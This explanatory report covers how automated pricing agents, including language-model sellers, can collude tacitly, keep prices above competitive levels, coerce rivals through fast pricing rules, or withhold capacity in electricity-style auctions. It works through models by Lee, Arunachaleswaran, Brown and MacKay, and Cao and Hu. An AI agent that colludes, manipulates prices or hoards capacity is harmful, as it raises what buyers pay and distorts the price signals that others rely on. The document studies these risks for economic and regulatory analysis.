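# Collusion, price manipulation and capacity hoarding among AI agents in automated markets

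## What competitive market models assume about sellers

Sellers can use collusion, price manipulation and capacity hoarding to earn more than they would under competition. Economists have long studied these strategies in firms run by people. Software agents, meaning programs that set prices, place bids, trade, or sell computing work to one another, can follow the same strategies, whether or not anyone intends it. Judging whether they do requires a description of how the market would work without these strategies, which a few simple models provide.

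Australia's National Electricity Market is an example of an automated market. Owners of power stations and batteries in five regions offer to supply or use electricity at stated prices. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers first and works upwards until it has met demand. Every generator it calls on receives the price offered by the last one needed. Firms can revise their offers until the last moment. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*, they did so 5.4 million times in 2020 and 73 million times (about 200,000 a day) in 2025. The regulator attributes the growth to automated bidding, which it thinks may make prices more efficient but also raises the risk of manipulation and collusion.

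According to the energy news site RenewEconomy, bidding software for a battery monitors the market, estimates when electricity will be most valuable, turns the estimate into bids and acts on the operator's instructions. The software handles both buying and selling, since a battery buys power to charge and sells it later. How much the software decides is disputed. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) describes algorithms that set the timing, price or quantity of a bid with little or no human intervention, and attributes to them the vast majority of revised offers from batteries and renewable plants. Fluence, which supplies bidding software, replied in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that human traders set the strategy and often trigger the change that the algorithm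 carries out.

In retail, software sets many prices, but people still do nearly all the buying. US shops and restaurants use AI tools that predict how customers will respond to a price, and legislators in at least 30 states have considered pricing bills this year (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, 2026). When the payment company Visa sent 22 AI agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026). Stripe, also a payment company, recorded $20 million of orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, compared with $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026, citing The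 New York Times). Shops where agents haggle with each other exist mainly as trials. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's Claude models bought and sold real goods for its staff for a week, with 69 participants, according to NDTV, who each had $100 to spend.

### A market with four sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied a market small enough to work through by hand. Four firms each sell one product. The products are similar but not identical, so some buyers will stay with a favourite that costs slightly more. Supplying one more unit costs a firm 1, and this cost of one more unit is the marginal cost. Each buyer takes one of the four products or nothing, and the share of buyers who choose firm $i$ depends on all four prices:

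$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 2 stands for the quality of the products. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. The smaller it is, the more buyers switch over a small gap in price. A firm's profit in one round is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

Suppose each firm cares only about the current round. A higher price earns more on every sale but drives some buyers away, mostly to rivals. With this demand formula, the two effects balance when the firm's margin over cost equals $0.25/(1-q_i)$, and all four firms meet that condition at a price of 1.33. This is the competitive price, which results when each seller maximises its own profit in a single round. If one firm alone moved to 1.50 or 1.20, its profit would drop from 0.08 to about 0.07. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only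 its own.

If one owner runs all four firms, the owner loses a sale only when a buyer buys nothing, not when a buyer switches between the firms' products. The best price therefore rises to 2.05, the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit. Profit per product is then about two and a half times as high, and nearly a quarter of buyers buy nothing, compared with fewer than 2% before.

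Four separate firms would each earn more if they all charged 2.05 instead of 1.33, but 2.05 is not a Nash equilibrium. If three of them hold that price and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leaves each of the others with 0.08. In a single round, this incentive to undercut protects buyers. It weakens when the same firms meet repeatedly, because rivals can respond to a cut with cuts of their own.

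Lee's market uses Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices and buyers choose among them. If the four products were identical, every buyer would choose the cheapest seller, and sellers would undercut one another until the price fell to the marginal cost of 1. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also takes the one-round Nash price as the competitive outcome. That price equals marginal cost for identical goods and is higher for differentiated ones, so a price above cost is not by itself a sign of collusion. A price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

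In Cournot competition, by contrast, sellers choose quantities, and the total quantity determines the price. Solving Lee's demand formula for firms that commit to quantities gives a price of about 1.80. These firms have less reason to expand, because their rivals will let prices fall to sell what they have committed to supply.

| | Price | Share of buyers per firm | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per firm |
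|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose prices (Bertrand) | 1.33 | 24.6% | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| Firms choose quantities (Cournot) | 1.80 | 22.5% | 10.2% | 0.18 |
| One owner (monopoly) | 2.05 | 19.1% | 23.7% | 0.20 |

The choice of benchmark matters a good deal for measurement. Many studies report a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

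The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A price of 1.80 scores about 0.82 if the firms choose prices, which looks like strong collusion. If they choose quantities, the same price scores 0, because it is the price that results when each firm maximises its own profit in a single round. The index can also mislead when prices are very high. Lee points out that firms pricing far above the monopoly level can lose so many buyers that their profit falls below the competitive level. The index then turns negative, even though buyers are paying more than the monopoly price.

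### What has to hold for competition to serve buyers

The single-round arithmetic gives buyers a low price only under certain conditions. Economists usually assume the following.

- No seller can move the price by itself. This holds fully only under perfect competition, where every seller is tiny and the price equals marginal cost. Lee's four firms each have some buyers who prefer their product, which is why they can charge 1.33 and not 1.
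- Sellers decide independently, each choosing what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do.
- Sellers offer the capacity they have whenever the price covers their cost. Lee's firms can serve everyone who turns up, so the question never arises there. In an electricity market on a still evening it does.
- Prices carry honest information about cost and scarcity. Investors build power stations where prices have been high, and they will build the wrong ones if someone has distorted those prices.
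- New sellers can enter. High profits then attract competitors, and no seller keeps its power for long.

Real markets rarely meet all of these assumptions, and regulators do not require them to. Australian electricity law requires the AER to look for "effective" competition, with independent rivalry, prices that follow underlying costs over the long term, and barriers to entry low enough that any substantial market power is temporary. A generator can hold such power for an evening without the market failing this test. The standard is sensible for electricity, where prices should sometimes rise when supply is short, but it also makes brief abuses of market power hard to distinguish from temporary shortages.

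The models also assume that buyers compare offers. AI agents might bring markets closer to this assumption, since they can check thousands of prices with little effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are cautious about this. Many economists expected the internet to produce something like Bertrand competition in identical goods, but price differences between sellers largely persisted. Comparing offers still took people time, and where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find the product that suits them and care less about the rest. Agents that match products to tastes well could strengthen that effect. Sellers may also respond to agents by making prices harder to compare.

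### How each strategy breaks an assumption

Collusion breaks the assumption that sellers decide independently. In explicit collusion, sellers use messages to agree on prices, quantities or shares of a market. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes two online poster sellers that agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to respond if it undercuts them. An algorithm that follows a rival's price increases and punishes its cuts can create that expectation without any communication between the firms. Buyers who pay 2.05 are equally badly off in both cases. The distinction matters because competition law is mostly built around agreements, and because tacit collusion leaves no messages as evidence.

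Two firms that never speak to each other can be hard to classify as independent if they buy their pricing from the same supplier, which knows the plans of both. The AER tells electricity firms that bids made through an outside provider must still reflect each firm's own plant, constraints and commercial intent.

Price manipulation means distorting a price or price signal that others rely on, in order to profit from the distortion. It breaks the assumption of honest information. The profit often comes from a different market. For instance, when power flows from a low-priced Australian region to a high-priced one, it creates a surplus equal to the price gap times the energy transferred, and the market operator auctions rights to that surplus in advance. A generator in the high-priced region that holds these rights gains when the gap widens, so it has less reason to run its plant. The Australian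 Energy Regulator (AER) considers this incentive worth monitoring, but infers from who bought the rights for 2025 that firms mainly wanted protection against price gaps.

If that generator did hold back, it would also be withholding capacity, which means offering less of its own capacity than is available, or pricing it so that it will not sell, in order to raise the market price. Withholding breaks the assumption that sellers offer what they have, and it can be profitable only where a seller can move the price. The difficult part of the definition to establish is the motive. A coal plant that moves its output into a high price band may be trying to raise the price, but it may equally be trying to avoid running at a loss around midday, when solar power is abundant. The AER thinks some coal generators were trying to avoid such losses.

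A capacity hoarder buys, reserves or occupies more capacity than it can use, to keep others who need it from using it. This differs from withholding, in which a seller leaves its own plant idle and gains from a higher price on what it still sells. A hoarder has to pay for the capacity it ties up, and needs to recover that cost from rivals who now go short or have to buy from it. In a market like the one in the COALESCE model, where AI agents hire one another for tasks, an agent could book specialist agents it has no work for. Available capacity would then go unused, and a newcomer that needed it could not start, so hoarding also breaks the assumption of free entry.

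Crowding counts as hoarding only when someone intends to keep a resource from others. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers flooded with applications because AI has made applying almost effortless. The applications use up the employers' attention, but no applicant set out to deny it to the others.

### The agents that researchers study

Most pricing software in online shops is simpler than the agents studied in research. It follows if-then rules that the seller picks from a menu, such as matching the lowest rival price, or cutting the price by a set amount after losing the "Buy Box", the slot in which a marketplace shows a single offer. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such tools remain far more common in online retail than learning systems. Research on learning agents is therefore partly about how sellers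 may set prices in the future.

Trial-and-error learners start with no knowledge of markets. The best-known example is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. It tries a price, observes the profit, adjusts the estimate and gradually favours the prices that have done well. Its goal is a formula, and researchers can inspect every number it stores. Learning is slow. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, markets in which every algorithm learned only from its own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take a shop more than eleven years.

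A language-model agent is a large language model with a goal, information and the power to act, such as by setting a price or sending a message. It is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it doesn't have to learn from market experience that rivals may match a price cut. Lee briefly instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and gave it the marginal cost, the number of firms and the permitted price range. The instructions left out the demand formula and did not mention undercutting or coordination. Each round, the model received a table of the last 20 rounds and its own previous notes, and replied with a price, a plan and an insight, the last two in at most 40 words each. These notes are readable, unlike the stored numbers of a Q-learning algorithm, but Lee treats them only as a record of what the agents wrote, because a model's stated reasoning may not match the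 computation that produced its price.

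## Theory: why sellers can profit by keeping prices high together

When the same sellers compete repeatedly, undercutting brings a seller extra profit at once but reduces its later profit when rivals respond. Whether a seller undercuts depends on how much weight it gives to later profit, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission.

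### When undercutting stops paying

Suppose all four sellers in Lee's market charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and follow the same rule. Each keeps to that price as long as the others do, and if anyone ever charges less, all of them go back to the competitive price for good. Economists call this permanent reversion to competition. Let $\pi^M$ be a seller's profit per round at the monopoly price, $\pi^C$ its profit at the competitive price, and $\pi^D$ the most it can earn in one round by undercutting while the others hold. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that holds the monopoly price forever earns

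$$\pi^M(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta}$$

A seller that undercuts earns $\pi^D$ once and the competitive profit ever after, which is worth $\pi^D+\delta\pi^C/(1-\delta)$. Holding is at least as good as undercutting when

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^C}$$

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from a price cut. The bottom is that gain plus the profit the seller gives up in each later round.

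In Lee's market, $\pi^C$ is 0.0815 and $\pi^M$ is 0.2011. A seller whose rivals all charge 2.05 does best by cutting its price to about 1.605, which is slightly better than the cut to 1.50 described earlier. It then serves 59% of buyers and earns 0.355. The threshold discount factor is therefore (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. With a discount factor of 0.5, undercutting is worth 0.44 in total and holding the high price is worth 0.40, so the seller cuts. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding is worth 2.01 and undercutting 1.09, so the seller holds.

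A threshold of 0.56 is easy to meet. If the discount factor reflects only the cost of borrowing, the threshold corresponds to an interest rate of 78% per round. Even a firm that changed its prices once a year would meet it, and software that changes them every hour would meet it by a wide margin. Impatience is therefore unlikely to keep automated sellers competitive.

Sellers that settle for a little less than the monopoly price need even less patience and still keep most of the gain from collusion. At a price of 1.80, which scores 0.82 on the collusion index, a seller can earn only 0.245 by undercutting, and the threshold falls to 0.40.

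The punishment must also be credible, meaning that rivals must want to carry it out once a seller has cut its price. Permanent reversion to the competitive price is credible because that price is a Nash equilibrium. Harsher punishments can support higher prices but are harder to make credible, since they also cost the punishers money. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival's vessels.

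Finally, the sellers must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would all cut prices in that round, because nobody could punish them afterward. Since prices would fall in the last round anyway, sellers would have nothing to lose by cutting them in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Lee told the language-model sellers that the game would last an unknown number of rounds.

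### More sellers, faster prices and poor visibility

Adding sellers makes collusion harder to sustain. When the products are identical, a seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole market, and the competitive profit is zero. The threshold with $n$ sellers is then $1-1/n$. It rises with $n$ because each seller gives up a smaller share of the collusive profit to take all of it for one round. Solving Lee's market for two and three sellers also gives a higher threshold with three, but both thresholds are lower than with identical products.

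| Sellers | Threshold, identical products | Threshold, Lee's market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The thresholds are lower in Lee's market because some buyers stay with their favourite product when a rival cuts its price. With four sellers of identical goods, a price cut multiplies a firm's profit by four, but in Lee's market it less than doubles it. The punishment for cutting is also milder, because a seller still earns 0.08 a round under competition. That raises the thresholds, but in this market the smaller gain from cutting lowers them by more.

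Entry has a similar effect. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in each future round a newcomer enters with probability $\mu$ and forces the price down to cost. The threshold for two sellers of identical goods then rises from 0.5 to $1/(2-\mu)$, because a seller has less to lose by cutting its price now if high prices may collapse anyway.

Faster price changes, by contrast, make collusion easier to sustain. If every seller has to keep its price for $T$ periods, one that undercuts earns the extra profit for all $T$ periods before anyone can respond, and the threshold discount factor rises to the $T$-th root of the original one. In Lee's four-seller market, firms need a monthly discount factor of 0.56 if they reprice every month and 0.95 if they reprice once a year. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government has used the same logic against its suppliers by buying vaccines in bulk.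 Larger contracts make undercutting more tempting, and the longer wait for the next contract delays any retaliation.

All of this assumes that sellers see a cut when it happens. The economist George Stigler raised the problem of hidden cuts in 1964, and Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed it formally in 1984. Ivaldi and colleagues use a simple version in which two sellers of identical goods each see only their own price and sales, and demand occasionally disappears for a round by chance. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether it has had bad luck or its rival has undercut it. If it always assumed bad luck, the rival could cut freely, so the sellers must start a price war after any round without sales, long enough to make cheating unprofitable. Even if they never returned to high prices after a war, collusion would require

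$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{2(1-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is now the chance that demand disappears. At 20% the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and above 50% no amount of patience is enough. One consequence is awkward for anyone reading price data. In this model price wars break out although nobody has cheated, so a spell of low prices does not show that sellers are competing.

Pricing software that constantly checks rivals' prices removes much of this uncertainty and responds quickly. Both changes lower the threshold, but neither determines which price the sellers collude on.

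### What can last and what will happen

Charging the monopoly price under the threat of permanent reversion is only one of many possible arrangements. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives one version of the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games: any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, if the sellers are patient enough and their strategies punish whoever departs from the pattern. In Lee's market, patient sellers could hold 1.40, 1.80 or 2.05 indefinitely, or take turns at being cheapest. They could also charge the competitive price of 1.33 in every round, which is always an equilibrium too.

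So the theorem rules out very little. It shows that high prices can last once sellers have reached them, but gives no reason to expect sellers to reach them. Bichler and colleagues call repeated-game theory a theory of existence, not selection, and Ivaldi and colleagues likewise say that it doesn't predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. People who aren't allowed to talk to each other have to find some obvious price to settle on, which is harder when there are more sellers or their products differ. For software, the outcome depends on how each program chooses and revises its prices, and on what it knows at the start. The theory is consistent with an algorithm either keeping prices high or competing, and only evidence about particular agents can settle which is more likely.

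### Sellers that learn without regret

Research on learning algorithms tries to fill this gap by asking where a given way of adjusting prices leads. Much of it measures performance by regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made in hindsight by charging the single best price in every round, taking its rival's prices as they were. If $x_t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, $y_t$ the rival's price and $u$ the seller's profit, regret after $T$ rounds is

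$$R(T)=\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)$$

A no-regret algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than $T$, so that average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. Swap regret is more demanding. It replaces the single price $p$ with a rule $s$ that assigns a substitute to each price the seller used:

$$R_{\text{swap}}(T)=\max_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(s(x_t),y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)$$

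A shop might charge 5 on some days and 8 on others. Ordinary regret measures how much more it would have earned by charging one price every day. Swap regret also measures how much more it would have earned by charging 7 on each day that it charged 8.

The difference matters for collusion because if two sellers both have vanishing swap regret, their prices become competitive. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) showed this in work that led to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, which proposes that regulators test sellers' own pricing data for vanishing swap regret. Intuitively, when a seller charges the highest price in use, its rival is charging the same or less, and a slightly lower price would have won more sales. An algorithm with vanishing swap regret therefore stops using that price, the next one down becomes the highest, and the process repeats. Bichler and colleagues note that when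 goods are identical and prices move in fixed steps, each seller ends up earning no more than the margin of one step.

Ordinary no-regret gives no such guarantee. Two sellers' prices can move together so that no single fixed price would have earned either seller more, even though both prices stay well above cost. Many no-regret algorithms nearly always choose whatever has worked best so far, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices do become competitive when both sellers use algorithms of this kind. However, their upper limit on the time this takes is too large to be of much practical reassurance. It contains the factor $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of possible prices, and with 20 prices that factor has 79 digits. Actual learning may be far quicker than the limit.

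In the main case of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, only one of the two sellers is a learner. The sellers have no costs and offer identical goods at prices up to 1. The buyer always buys from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The learner sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm. The other seller, the optimiser, looks for the pricing policy that earns it the most against that algorithm.

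The optimiser can raise prices even if it ignores everything the learner does. Suppose it picks a price at random between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges $x$, it makes the sale with probability $1-x$ and earns $x(1-x)$ on average, which is highest at $x=0.5$. The learner therefore settles on 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The optimiser makes the sale in the half of the rounds when its price is below 0.5, and earns about 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price almost to zero.

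A better-chosen set of random prices has a much larger effect. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimiser's best fixed distribution for a market with 100 possible prices. It makes the learner almost indifferent between every price from 0.36 to 0.98, with a slight preference for the highest, so the learner charges 0.98. The optimiser charges more than that in a little over a third of the rounds, which gives the learner the sale, and undercuts the learner in the rest. Each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74.

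This outcome involves no threat, because the optimiser's prices do not depend on anything the learner has done. If the learner's algorithm has no swap regret, each seller's method is almost exactly the best possible response to the other's. The result that learners without swap regret compete does not apply here, because the optimiser's own regret is very large. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, and against a rival that always charges 0.98, the optimiser would have earned 0.97 a round by charging 0.97 every time. If it had actually done so, the learner would have lowered its price too.

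The model is narrow, with two sellers and a buyer who always buys, however high the price. The proofs also cover buyers who do not all choose the cheapest offer, provided they are sensitive enough to price, but the proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price. The figure of 0.74 comes from computation. One may also doubt that many shops would deliberately set prices at random, but Roth, one of the paper's five authors, argues in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that a simple policy which ignores rivals might be a natural choice for a seller on a site like Amazon. The exact probabilities matter little, because any policy that earns the optimiser as much as uniform random pricing keeps prices well above the competitive level.

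### Faster software as a commitment

The other seller in that market exploits the learner's predictability. Brown and MacKay (2019) also start from predictability in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, but they make a different argument. A firm that installs software to react to a rival's price commits itself to reacting, at least until it changes the software, and rivals take that into account.

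Suppose one seller can change its price only once a week and the other can do so within the hour. The fast seller will spend almost the whole week at whatever price is most profitable given the slow seller's price. If the slow seller cuts its price, it wins few customers because the fast seller cuts too. If the slow seller raises its price, the fast seller also raises its own, but by less. The slow seller therefore has good reason to start with a high price.

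In the two-seller version of Lee's market, sellers who choose at the same moment each charge 1.47 and earn 0.22. When the slow seller moves first and the fast one replies, the slow seller charges about 1.64 and earns 0.24, and the fast one charges about 1.54 and earns 0.29. Both gain, and the fast seller gains more while charging less. The second case scores about 0.37 on the collusion index, although neither seller punishes the other and the fast one picks its most profitable price at every moment.

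If both sellers use software that responds to the other's price, prices can go higher still. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown give the example of a rule that lowers a firm's price by one cent for every three cents its rival's price falls. In the two-seller market, a pair of such rules can hold both prices at about 1.62. If each rule matched the other's cuts in full, neither seller could gain customers by cutting, and both could stay at the monopoly price of 1.93. Brown and MacKay exclude strategies that reward cooperation and punish departures from it, and regard these outcomes as competitive. The distinction is rather fine, because a rule that will match a price cut at once looks much like a mild threat to a seller considering one, even if the programmer only wanted to keep up with the market.

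Faster pricing can also make ordinary collusion harder. It raises $\pi^C$, the profit sellers earn without colluding, so they lose less when competition returns. In the condition for permanent reversion, a higher $\pi^C$ raises the threshold.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), a later paper by Brown and MacKay, does involve pressure on the rival. In its model, one firm with faster pricing software commits for many periods to a rule designed around its rival's incentives, so that a high price is the rival's most profitable choice. This works even if the rival cares only about the current period and could never sustain collusion. The fast firm can earn more than it would under full collusion, and buyers can end up worse off than they would under full collusion. One firm with fast software is therefore enough to keep prices high, whereas permanent reversion requires every seller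 to be patient.

### Sellers that share one model

Competing sellers may also get their pricing advice from the same source. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that ask the same large language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and follow its recommendation. In the paper's main example, a seller's profit is as follows:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
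| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

In each round the model leans towards either high or low prices, and its propensity is the probability that it leans high. Each seller receives a recommendation that matches this lean with probability $\rho$, called the output fidelity, and the opposite recommendation otherwise. The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. The propensity rises if sellers told to charge high prices earned more on average than those told to charge low prices, and falls if they earned less.

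Take a model that leans high half the time. At a fidelity of 0.85, when one seller is told to charge high, the other has been told the same 75% of the time. High recommendations then earn 2.62 on average and low ones 2.38, so retraining pushes the model towards high prices. At a fidelity of 0.70 the sellers receive conflicting advice more often, high recommendations earn only 2.37 against 2.63, and retraining pushes the other way. The tipping point is

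$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

where $r$ measures how profitable high prices are. In the example $r$ is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.789. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, two outcomes are stable, and the starting point decides between them. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model whose propensity starts above 0.15 moves to 0.85, and one that starts lower falls to zero.

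Two common practices make high prices more likely. Firms that want consistent advice set the model to answer with as little randomness as possible, which raises fidelity. Providers also retrain rarely because it is expensive, so each retraining uses a large batch of data, which averages out the chance results that might have moved the model towards low prices. In Cao and Hu's simulations, which began at a propensity of one half, 15% of runs ended with high prices when the model was retrained after every round, and all of them did when it was retrained after every 64 rounds. Each setting was run only 20 times.

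The argument is weakest in its assumption that sellers follow the advice. The profit table shows that a seller always earns 0.5 more by charging low, whatever its rival does. An obedient seller therefore builds up swap regret every time it charges high, and could discover the gain by trying a lower price once. Retraining misses this because it compares sellers who received different advice, and doesn't measure what a seller told to charge high would have earned by ignoring it. Cao and Hu reply that overriding an automated system is costly, and that occasional disobedience has the same effect as lower fidelity. Enough disobedience makes the market competitive. The model also leaves out the sales histories that real sellers would give the software, which could lead the software to advise each seller differently.

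Some sellers may knowingly accept shared advice. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that use predictions about individual customers to set prices. Buyers do worse as the firms' predictions become more alike. When buyers are very sensitive to price, firms have a growing incentive to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for better coordination.

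### Whether high prices without threats are collusion

Economists have usually used the word "collusion" to mean something narrower than high prices. Joseph Harrington's definition, which Calvano and colleagues adopted, requires "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. On this view, high prices without such a scheme must come from a failure to optimise, and should disappear as sellers get better at pricing. Calvano's Q-learning sellers met the definition because they learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices. The sellers in Cao and Hu's model fail to optimise, so their case fits the traditional view quite well.

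The learner and the optimiser do not fit this definition of collusion. Neither threatens the other and neither could do noticeably better, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition may need to be wider. Hartline disagrees, telling Quanta Magazine that "collusion is a two-way thing", meaning that a single seller must always be able to choose not to collude. In his view, a learner without swap regret has made that choice, even if its rival's behaviour leaves prices high. He would allow only pricing algorithms without swap regret, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends a similar requirement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) argues that the weaker standard of ordinary regret is not enough, because a rival can steer an algorithm that meets only that standard into charging high prices.

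Such a rule would catch the optimiser, whose regret is large. Roth objects that it would also catch any shop that prices badly, which has never been illegal. The economist Mallesh Pai adds in the same article that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator has little to base a case on beyond a sense that prices are wrong.

Several researchers now avoid the word "collusion", Bichler and colleagues because of its legal meaning. Cao and Hu called the high-price outcome collusive in January 2026, but their June revision is titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, and its abstract does not mention collusion. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) treat high prices from competing algorithms as a harm to consumers that is separate from collusion and calls for its own policy response.

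## Theory: why withholding capacity and distorting prices can pay

A seller that owns enough of a market's capacity can raise the price by selling less, without help from its rivals. It earns the extra profit in the same round, so it doesn't need to be patient.

### Withholding when every seller receives the same price

In an auction like the one in Australia's electricity market, every accepted seller receives the price of the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. Suppose buyers need 100 units whatever the price. Firm A has 40 units that cost it $20 each. Several small rivals together offer 80 units at their cost, which is also $20 each. A backup plant has 30 units that cost $60 each.

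If A offers all its capacity, the market has 120 units at $20, so the price is $20 and A earns nothing above its cost. If A withholds 25 units, only 95 units are left at $20, and the operator has to buy the last five from the backup plant. Every seller then receives $60 per unit. A earns $40 above cost on each of the 15 units it still sells, or $600, and the buyers' bill triples from $2,000 to $6,000.

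The rivals collect $3,200 of the extra $4,000 without having changed anything, and another $200 covers the higher cost of running the backup plant for five units. A withheld more than it needed to, because the backup plant runs whenever A withholds more than 20 units. In whole units, A would earn the most, $760, by withholding 21 and selling 19.

A general condition follows from comparing the two choices. Let $c$ be a seller's cost per unit. If it offers everything, it sells $q_0$ units at a price of $p_0$. If it withholds, it sells only $q_1$ units, at a higher price $p_1$. Withholding pays when

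$$(p_1-p_0)\,q_1 \;>\; (p_0-c)\,(q_0-q_1)$$

The left side is the gain on the units the seller still sells, and the right side is the profit it gives up on the units it withholds.

Firm A loses nothing by withholding, because it makes no profit on a unit sold at $20. Suppose instead that the rivals' units cost $50 and are offered at that price. Without withholding, A sells all 40 of its units at $50. If it withheld 21, it would gain $10 on each of the other 19, or $190, but lose $30 on each of the 21, or $630. So withholding is most attractive to a seller that would still have many units to sell, when the withheld units would barely cover their cost and the next offer is much higher. Advance sales make withholding less attractive. If A has already sold 19 units at a fixed price, a higher auction price earns it nothing more on them.

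A can raise the price because it is a pivotal seller, meaning the other sellers cannot meet demand at the current price. The market has 20 more cheap units than buyers need, and A owns more than 20. If twelve firms owned ten cheap units each, any one of them could shut down and the price would stay at $20. Whether a firm is pivotal also depends on demand, which changes by the hour in electricity markets.

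| Demand | Units A withholds | Units A sells | Price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | No gain from withholding | | $20 | $0 |
| 85 | 36 | 4 | $60 | $160 |
| 100 | 21 | 19 | $60 | $760 |
| 110 | 11 | 29 | $60 | $1,160 |

As demand grows, A withholds less and earns more, so the most profitable withholding is also the hardest to notice. Once demand exceeds 110 units, the rivals and the backup plant together cannot meet it at any price. At 115 units, buyers need five units from A, and only a price cap limits what A can charge for them. *Incentivizing Investment and Reliability* (Guo, Kroer and colleagues, 2023) mentions a price of $9,000 per megawatt-hour in the Texas power crisis of 2021. At that price, A's profit on five units would be $44,900.

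The usual measures of collusion don't detect this withholding. A is maximising its own profit in a single round, so $60 meets the definition of the competitive price used for Lee's four sellers, and a collusion index based on it would be zero. A would also pass the test for swap regret that Hartline and colleagues propose, because as long as its rivals offer everything at cost, A builds up regret only when it fails to withhold. The natural benchmark for measuring withholding is instead the price that would result if every plant offered all its capacity at cost, which here is $20.

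### Physical and economic withholding

A can withhold 21 units physically, by leaving them out of its offer, or economically, by offering them at $70, knowing that the operator will turn to the backup plant first. The price is $60 either way. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (Qin, Lestas and Xu, 2024) describes physical withholding as easy to identify, because anyone can compare an offer with the plant's rated capacity. To identify economic withholding, a regulator has to know what a unit costs the seller. That cost is mostly fuel for a gas plant, but for a battery it depends on future electricity prices.

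A battery that sells its energy now can't sell the same energy at the evening peak. Suppose it holds enough for one hour of sales and costs nothing to run, and that in every later hour the price has a 10% chance of being $500 and is otherwise zero. The average price is then $50. If only one hour remains after this one, the stored energy is also worth $50 on average, and the operator should not sell it for less. With two hours remaining it is worth $95, because if the price doesn't spike in the first hour, it may still spike in the second. With ten, the chance of at least one spike is 65%, and the energy is worth about $326. Even a battery far too small to affect the market can therefore have reason to ask more than six times the average price, although such an offer looks like withholding.

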